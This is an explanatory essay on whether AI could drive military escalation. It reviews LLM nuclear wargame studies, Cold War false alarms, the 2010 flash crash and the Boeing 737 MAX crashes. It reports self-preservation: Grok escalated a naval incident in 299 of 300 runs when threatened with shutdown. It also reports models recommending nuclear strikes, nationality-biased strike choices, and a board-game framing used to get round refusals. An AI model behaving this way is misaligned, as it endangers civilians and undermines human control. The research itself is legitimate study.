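Payne's rules also made concessions a losing move. A side that proposed a ceasefire while the other attacked lost territory, and the game ended once one side had a large enough lead. A side could still win after launching a full nuclear attack if the other side didn't launch one. In the scenario where Gemini chose to do this, Payne's briefing had described hesitation as certain destruction and "decisive nuclear action" as necessary for success. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026)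 reasonably concludes that nobody can extrapolate from scenarios this extreme to the real world.

Every one of Payne's games had a winner, but other AI-run games have ended differently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a set in which nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Payne's three models behaved quite differently under the same rules, though, so those results depended on the models as well as the game.

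### The same question, five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested models on 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In each one, a model had to recommend one option from a list, without an opponent, a score or a story that builds over many turns. In 76 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis and can do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The rest cover arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another state from building them. The researchers put different countries into each scenario, added sentences that raised the stakes, and gave every version to each of eight models five times with the options shuffled. This produced 380,560 answers.

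In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Strikes made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and none of Claude's.

This looks very different from Payne's results, partly because players have many chances to use a nuclear weapon in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 per cent of games that long. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, crossed Payne's threshold in 64 per cent of its appearances, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap.

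The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, with a low of 25 per cent for DeepSeek and a high of 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would receive a single answer with a confident rationale, and could not tell that another attempt might give a different recommendation. Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

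The rate of nuclear threats and strikes depended more on which country the model advised than on the sentences added to the scenario. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences are not necessarily bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and advice that ignored this would be poor. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic strike as a possible response increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no clear difference for the other five models.

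A fixed list of options can also distort a model's advice. When the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The main test may therefore have recorded some answers as refusals to cooperate only because the list didn't include conditional cooperation.

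### A prompt in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes the advice models give. Nine models advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over an invented resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its rival could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The prompt described Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and did not mention civilians.

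When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese runs. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, the model recommended one in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. When Alpha was losing badly, the model nearly always recommended a launch in both languages.

The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test with Alpha winning, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without that instruction, Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs on the same English prompt, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate, even though the instruction had no bearing on the crisis.

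Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bomb dwells on its victims, and that models learn this emphasis in training. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Models were not reliably restrained in other languages. With Alpha winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs, 13 per cent of Japanese runs, and every French or Portuguese run.

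Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. The objective they were given was badly specified. Alpha's leaders asked to win without mentioning anything else they presumably cared about, and the models chose the move that won. Sonnet sometimes raised moral concerns without being asked. In the English runs with Alpha winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral words such as "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17.

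### Newer models

Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in these studies. In November 2026 the writer Samuel Fitoussi informally tested some of the newer versions, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, and published the test on a personal website. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes a country whose enemy is about to kill 1,000 of its civilians with a missile. The country can prevent this only by destroying the launcher, which would kill 1,000 of the enemy's civilians.

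Sonnet's answer depended on the nationality of those civilians. It never struck in 32 runs when they were American, but it struck 13 times when they were French, 21 times when they were from a fictional country, and 27 times when they were Chinese or Iranian. It never mentioned nationality in its explanations. When it played the United States against China, it called the strike proportionate because the harm on each side was equal, but when it played China against the United States, it gave the same equality as a reason not to strike.

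The test is small, and Fitoussi used one basic scenario, but a gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is far too large to be chance. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern, so a good result for one model is a poor guide even to others from the same company. The explanations are more worrying for anyone who has to review such advice. Each would look like sound legal reasoning to an officer who saw only that one, and the bias appears only when somebody swaps the countries and asks again.

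In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, an AI managed a minor naval incident in which nobody had been hurt. All five models chose a diplomatic protest every time. When Fitoussi added that choosing de-escalation again would get the AI shut down and replaced by equally competent diplomats, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs, while the other models almost always accepted the shutdown. This is the only result here in which a model behaved as if it had a stake of its own, and it depended on a shutdown threat that few governments would have any reason to include.

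### Where does the escalation come from?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' failure to de-escalate to their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also overstate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

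In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that models escalate because of how the games are designed. They had models play two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. The models could write any move they liked and set their own goals, and they found ways out of the crisis. They did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

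League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also caution that their games had different goals from Payne's and let players write their own moves, which Payne's did not. But players wrote their own moves in all three of League and Dawson's versions, so the new goal is the most likely reason for the change between those versions.

GPT-5.2's results also suggest that the set-up affects what a model does. It chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. It crossed Payne's tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In Touchent's contest it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition. The model was the same each time, so its training alone cannot explain the range. Training matters too, because Claude Opus 4.6 never launched on Touchent's English prompt when Alpha was level or ahead. Schneider's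 remark about LeMay therefore seems too strong, although many models are ready to act like LeMay if the briefing gives them a contest to win and leaves out the consequences.

### Making models more cautious

Elbaum and Panter tested whether two changes to the set-up would reduce escalation. They repeated a version of the 2024 game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. One change was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The other was to add a few dozen words to the prompt.

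| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to plan how to balance its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

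Making the model write out a plan to avoid escalation greatly reduced escalation, but merely telling it about escalation had little effect. Nuclear attacks, already rare, stopped with the de-escalation prompt. These changes are free and need no technical skill. However, the model still escalated to some degree under every condition, and each result comes from only ten runs. The study also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the restraint might have been the kind that invites an attack. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when it held back.

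Elbaum and Panter's results do not quite support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The results show that a sentence in the prompt can make a model's advice less escalatory, but League and Dawson's games suggest that a sentence can also make it more escalatory. In a real crisis, the staff writing the prompt would be short of time and under orders to prevail, and their wording would probably reflect that. A low temperature setting would make the model's answers more consistent, even when the advice was bad.

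According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that purpose. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in the models.

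### From a game to a real crisis

None of this shows that a language model is about to start a nuclear war. Payne points out that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of them. There is also no evidence that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because none of these nuclear tests included human players. Human players would be an imperfect benchmark anyway, because games give them a strong bias towards action too, as League and Dawson note.

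The tests also leave out many of the conditions under which real advice would be given. Most of the wargames involve invented states with no history of living with each other's weapons. A single model plays the leader, with no diplomat or lawyer to object. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game format removes these refusals, which would be useless to a general but would not escalate a crisis.

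Other simplifications could make the tests too reassuring. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so the models never faced an enemy that retaliated or had to escape a losing position. A model may also repeat history instead of examining the situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A model that repeated Cold War history in the same way would give its worst advice in a crisis without precedent.

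Panda and Reddie argue that games between models are evidence about models, and provide little evidence about how people would behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict a war between human governments. The objection is weaker when the question is what advice a model would give a commander, because that depends on how models behave.

The findings that recur in different set-ups are therefore the most relevant to a model that drafts options. Models suggest nuclear threats far more readily than nuclear strikes, and Jensen and colleagues worry that decision-support tools with this tendency could make such threats seem normal. A commander reading a list of options could reject the strike as absurd and settle on the threat as the moderate choice. The advice also changes with the wording of the prompt and the countries involved, and sometimes it changes even when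 the input is the same.

It is less clear that a model would leave concessions off a list of options. Payne's models did not use the concessions available to them, but they were choosing a move in a contest that punished giving ground, not drafting a range of options. When Jensen and colleagues let models propose their own answers, the models mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Of the 12 proposals that clearly departed from a model's usual choice, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. This sample is tiny, but it suggests that asking a model for several options is safer than asking it for one.

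People respond to what a model produces. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, human players representing NATO members faced a Russian team run by AI. The institute found that the AI could keep effective pressure on them and shape the course of the crisis. Officers who train this way may enter a real confrontation expecting Russia to act as the model did. If a model also determines the outcome of each move, as in the game by Rivera and colleagues, its assumptions shape both how the enemy behaves and what happens when players resist.

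Staff could catch some of these problems before the advice reached a commander by asking the same question several times, swapping the countries and removing the deadline. They could then pass on the spread of answers instead of a single recommendation. In the benchmark, repeating the question would have produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice on about one crisis prompt in four.

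## Could an automated system start a war that no government wanted?

Commanders can ignore a language model's advice. Other automated systems could give people less opportunity to intervene, or mislead them without offering any advice at all. There are at least four ways in which such a system might lead to an unwanted war:

1. A warning system reports a missile attack that isn't happening. Leaders believe they have minutes to act, and they launch their own missiles before the enemy's can destroy them.
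2. Two uncrewed boats collide in disputed waters. Software on one side treats the collision as an attack and opens fire, the other side's software fires back, and more weapons join in before any commander understands what has happened.
3. A drone strays across a border because of a navigation fault. The government on the other side assumes that someone ordered the flight and makes a deliberate show of force. The drone's owners take this for unprovoked aggression and respond in turn.
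4. A government trusts software that forecasts a quick and cheap victory. It attacks, the enemy survives and fights on, and both sides are stuck in a long war.

In the last case, one government does want a war, but not the war that results. By late 2026, nobody had publicly shown that any war began in one of these ways, so the evidence comes mainly from near misses, games and a stock-market crash.

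### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bomber force. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The attack was a simulation from test data that had got into the live warning system, as GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later described. The alarm ended when officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or the computer had caused it (Hartinger,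 1980).

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next false alarms. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 28 May 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, at first for only six seconds. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. The count soon jumped to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC told its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

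Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected no launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. But some procedures kept running. The Pentagon's duty officer called a formal conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which also prompted an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

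NORAD then installed a program to catch the error. The program failed on 6 June, when the false numbers returned and SAC's crews started their engines again. Officers recognised the mistake within minutes, as they had three days earlier.

In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former defense secretary Robert Gates recounts that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates connects the story with the 1979 simulation, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because that alarm began in the middle of the night and the faulty chip was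 producing numbers made of 2s and zeros.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch, and then four more. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its warning system only that year. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and judged the alarm false. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile field in Montana, which resembled the glow of rocket engines.

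Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with saving the world. Several higher levels of command would also have assessed the warning, and Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, rather than in response to a satellite alarm. His decision still took courage, because the system's designers had been proud of leaving the assessment to computers.

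Hart and Goldwater likewise deny that the United States came close to nuclear war in June 1980. Sending crews to their bombers protects the aircraft, and an attack would require many further decisions. Officers were also used to false alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held 147 conferences, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. They moved to the next level of alarm only four times, and never to the final one, which would have brought in the president. But frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore a real warning, as Brown feared. An analyst who reviews a program that is almost always right faces the opposite risk of trusting it when it is wrong.

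The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism. If one of the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to war, but a few lucky escapes cannot show that the risk is small. Each side could also have seen the other's precautions. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own and set off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

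In every case, somebody had a reason for doubt that was independent of the faulty part. In June 1980, duty officers could see that the raw sensor readings contradicted the computer's output because both appeared on the same boards. An AI that combined satellite and radar data into a single estimate of the threat could remove that safeguard if officers saw only the estimate.

AI could also make false alarms rarer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe the optimists' case that software can sift large amounts of sensor data faster than people, giving leaders more accurate warnings and more time to think. They also note that such software is hard to train because there is so little data on real nuclear attacks. Training data would probably also have missed a rare event like the clouds over Montana.

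Based on this record, a false warning is unlikely to start a war in peacetime as long as people can check it against independent sensors. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a warning of attack fits what leaders already expect.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated weapons on opposing sides have not yet escalated out of control against each other in any publicly known battle. People who fear this will happen usually point to the "flash crash", when American share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour.

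It began with a mutual fund group's single large sale of E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official investigation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

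| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. For nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, help to absorb them. |
| About 2:41 | The high-frequency traders start selling what they have bought. Volume rises, so the mutual fund's program sells faster. |
| Just before 2:45:28 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly among themselves. Buy orders fall below 1 per cent of the morning's level. |
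| 2:45:28 | The exchange's own software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini price is almost back to where it started. |

The selling program sold more contracts when trading volume rose, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb them. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target would be 1,800. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by selling the same contracts back and forth, the target would rise to 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. In the last seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

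None of this required a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders followed their usual pattern during the crash. These traders and slower ones with a similar role never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, and were neither able nor willing to keep 75,000.

The pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. The market rose even though the selling program kept running until 2:51. But the pause covered only E-minis. Prices of some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that regulators then extended pauses to individual stocks, halting trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five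 minutes.

### From a flash crash to a flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that military systems could interact in the same way and cause a "flash war". Each side's programs would respond to the other's faster than people could follow. He later told 80,000 Hours that competition drives this, because people have to go faster to keep up with competitors.

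The analogy holds in two ways. The crash shows that programs can cause a disaster together even when each works as its owner intended, so testing one side's weapons alone would not rule out a flash war. It also shows that a program can react to the effects of its own actions as if they were independent events. A defence system that treated enemy radar activity as a sign of hostility might switch on its own radars, prompt the enemy to switch on more, and treat the increase as a sign that an attack was coming. Traders could at least study years of records of how their programs behaved in the same market, but armies keep their software secret from the forces it is most likely to meet.

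But trading programs are meant to deal with each other all day, while most weapons need permission to fire. Commanders can limit where an automated weapon operates, what it may attack and how much ammunition it carries. Distance and supplies also slow the fighting. Someone has to reload a drone boat that has fired its missiles, and ships a day away cannot join in within seconds. Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, contrasts these limits with cyber conflict, which already moves at machine speed and has no such limits. A flash war is therefore easiest to imagine between computer networks, or between missile defences and drones already within range of each other.

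Automated fighting would be harder to stop than automated trading. The E-mini exchange could see every order and halt every trader at once, but nobody has that power over two hostile armies. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania suggests circuit breakers for military AI. A country could build one into its own weapons, but it might hesitate to let them stop firing without knowing whether the enemy's would stop too.

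The effects would also last longer. Share prices recovered because investors still valued the companies at roughly what they had earlier that day, and exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades. A government whose sailors had just died would not go back to its earlier view of the other side. Even so, the machines by themselves could probably fight only a short, destructive battle. Turning it into a war would normally take further orders from people, unless governments had already authorised automatic retaliation on a larger scale.

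### When a machine's action looks like a signal

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame to study how deterrence changes when machines make some of the decisions. In its scenario, China had become the strongest power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to contain it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the work, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The mood changed completely the first time people were killed in the game.

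Some of the players' choices made this more likely. According to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's report on the game, they raised or lowered the autonomy of their weapons to show how determined they were. A high setting shows determination by creating a real risk that an incident will get out of hand. The report also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. A captain might notice that an opposing ship had turned its guns away, but software would take account of this only if its designers had thought of it.

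RAND found that crewed systems may also deter an attack better than uncrewed ones. This makes sense if a government seems more committed when it puts its own people in harm's way. When an uncrewed ship opens fire, the other side also can't assume that someone on board gave the order, as it could with a crewed ship. The government that owns the ship may claim it malfunctioned, but it could say the same if it had ordered the attack, and it may itself need days to find out what happened.

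This was one exploratory game, so it can show how an escalation might happen but not how likely it is. The think tank CSIS got a more reassuring result from a series of crisis games in early 2023, in which it randomly varied how much AI a rival power had. *Algorithmic Stability*, its report on the games, found that the level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They generally tried to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The two findings are compatible because CSIS was testing how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, whereas in RAND's game the speed of the machines themselves caused problems.

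Using automation as a threat is an old idea in nuclear strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window cannot swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who lets a computer decide whether to launch gives up control in much the same way, because the consequences will not affect the computer's decision unless someone programs it to take them into account.

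Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat would work on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Some read a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat that Russian leaders would carry out themselves, and others an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system. Both kinds of explicit threat were more believable than the vague one and made people more willing to give in. All three studies found some evidence that automating an explicit threat made it more believable or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

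Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use was more likely when the threat was automated, but the MPs did not. This is worrying because the MPs are closer to the decision. Automated threats also had a drawback for Russia, since they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. The experiment suggests that a reckless government might find the tactic worth trying, but it cannot show that the tactic would succeed in a crisis, because the respondents were not facing a real nuclear threat.

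The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, because it feared that an American strike might kill its leaders before they could respond. Once someone had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker. The best argument for such a system is that a leader who trusts it has less reason to launch in a hurry on a doubtful warning. Perimeter also left the final step to a person, and a false alarm caused by a few wrong digits, like the one at NORAD, would not have met its conditions. Removing that person would make the threat of retaliation more believable because nobody could refuse to launch, but it would also make an error harder to stop.

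### Do wars begin by accident?

Some historians think this worry is misplaced. Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) argues that no war since 1700 was accidental. An incident may come first, but leaders then decide whether to fight over it, and the war is usually longer and bloodier than they intended. Marc Trachtenberg made a related argument about the First World War. In his view, leaders in 1914 understood that mobilising meant war and went ahead, whereas many people say that rigid mobilisation plans forced the war on Europe's governments.

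The record of accidents involving military technology mostly supports those who doubt that an automated system could start a war no government wanted. Iran did not go to war with the United States over Flight 655, and no government attacked another because of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983. Leaders can accept an apology for an accident if they want peace, and they don't need an accident to find a pretext for war.

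But a leader can choose war because of a false belief. Suppose a president orders a nuclear strike because a faulty warning has convinced them that 2,200 missiles are already on their way. By Blainey's definition this is a deliberate decision, not an accident, but neither government wanted the war, and it would not have happened without the faulty warning.

Computers have influenced those beliefs before. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing a secret American review from 1990, report that its operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already suspected. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise. The same review concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations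 with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

The suspicion came from the people who chose VRYAN's data, but VRYAN could make their fears look like the result of a calculation. A language model can do this more persuasively. Jensen and colleagues point out that models may shape the assessments that reach leaders even where governments have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

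The historians' case is also weaker when leaders have little time. The leaders of 1914 had about five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and the outbreak of general war, and they could exchange telegrams, consult allies and change their minds. A president with three to seven minutes to decide can do little more than accept or reject what the warning system shows. In all of Blainey's wars, people were also involved at every step between an incident and a reply. Those wars are good evidence about human leaders with time to think, but much weaker evidence about a conflict in which software has already replied.

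### A war that looks cheap

Blainey's explanation of war suggests that the promise of a quick victory is more dangerous than any malfunction. He thought wars usually start when two governments disagree about which of them is stronger, so that each expects to gain by fighting. Software that made one of them overconfident would widen the disagreement, even if it couldn't act by itself and wasn't very fast. The leaders who relied on it would still be making the kind of free choice that Blainey and Trachtenberg describe.

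Robots could also lead people to expect less harm from war. Wong says her team at RAND had wondered whether machines might one day fight only each other, without anyone noticing. The deaths in the team's game showed players how quickly a fight between machines could start killing people.

There is some experimental evidence that a technical advantage tempts people to strike. Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran crisis games with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world, and gave some groups a way to hack into the enemy's nuclear command system. Many of those groups used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of them launched a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The games did not involve AI, but software that reported finding all of an enemy's hidden missiles would create a similar temptation.

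Experts convened by RAND warned that AI could push countries into drastic steps by convincing them that their nuclear weapons had become easier to find and destroy (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Even inaccurate software could have this effect if a government feared that its rival believed the software worked.

The nearest real case is the 2026 war with Iran, which opened with a burst of strikes that Maven had helped to prepare. But no public evidence so far shows that Maven's speed influenced the decision to go to war, and governments relied on crushing first strikes long before they had AI. If anyone in Washington expected fast targeting to end the war quickly, they were too optimistic, since the American strikes went on for more than five weeks.

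## Could AI cause disasters in civilian roles in the same way?

Hospitals, airlines, power grids and banks also run on software that can act on an error before anyone notices it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some industries will have serious accidents sooner or later, even if everyone in them is careful and well-intentioned.

Perrow thought this happens where a system has two properties. Interactive complexity means the system's parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot follow as they happen. Tight coupling means a failure in one part quickly spreads to others, leaving operators little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a muddled timetable. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it fails. A nuclear power station has both properties.

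Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to let out pressure, as it should, but then stuck open. A light went out, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. They also thought, from a gauge reading, that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly small, and nobody had planned for all of them together.

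Perrow argues that extra safety devices do not always help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The second Patriot shooting in 2003 fits this argument well, because it happened under a standby procedure that commanders had added as a safeguard.

The main objection came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They included the US Navy, whose young aircraft carrier crews land jets on a moving deck close to fuel and bombs. The researchers attributed the low accident rate to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day the sailor's superiors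 held a ceremony to commend the sailor for reporting the loss.

A good safety record does not refute Perrow, because he claimed only that an accident will happen eventually. That makes his theory hard to test. It also makes it less useful to anyone deciding whether to run a power station, who needs to know how often accidents happen. Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's, partly because the military often failed to learn from its near misses.

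The Berkeley findings are also less reassuring about AI than about aircraft carriers. Carrier crews practise with equipment that changes slowly and whose dangers they know, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and cannot fully predict what a new one will do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software involved, MCAS, followed a short set of fixed rules rather than using AI, and it did what its engineers had specified.

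Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

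On 29 October 2018, that sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the captain raised it with a switch on the control column, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. The captain countered it more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer. The plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what was pushing the nose down. A different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and survived by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

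Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then told airlines to use that procedure. An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the regulator let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Its crew did cut the power, but the plane was going too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

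Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would catch such a fault within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The human check was therefore less reliable in practice than it was supposed to be, as it was for the Patriot.

The crashes support Perrow's critics more than they support him. He distinguished accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly from those in which one part fails and the rest follows predictably, and the MAX crashes were closer to the second kind. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing could have prevented both crashes by taking such questions more seriously.

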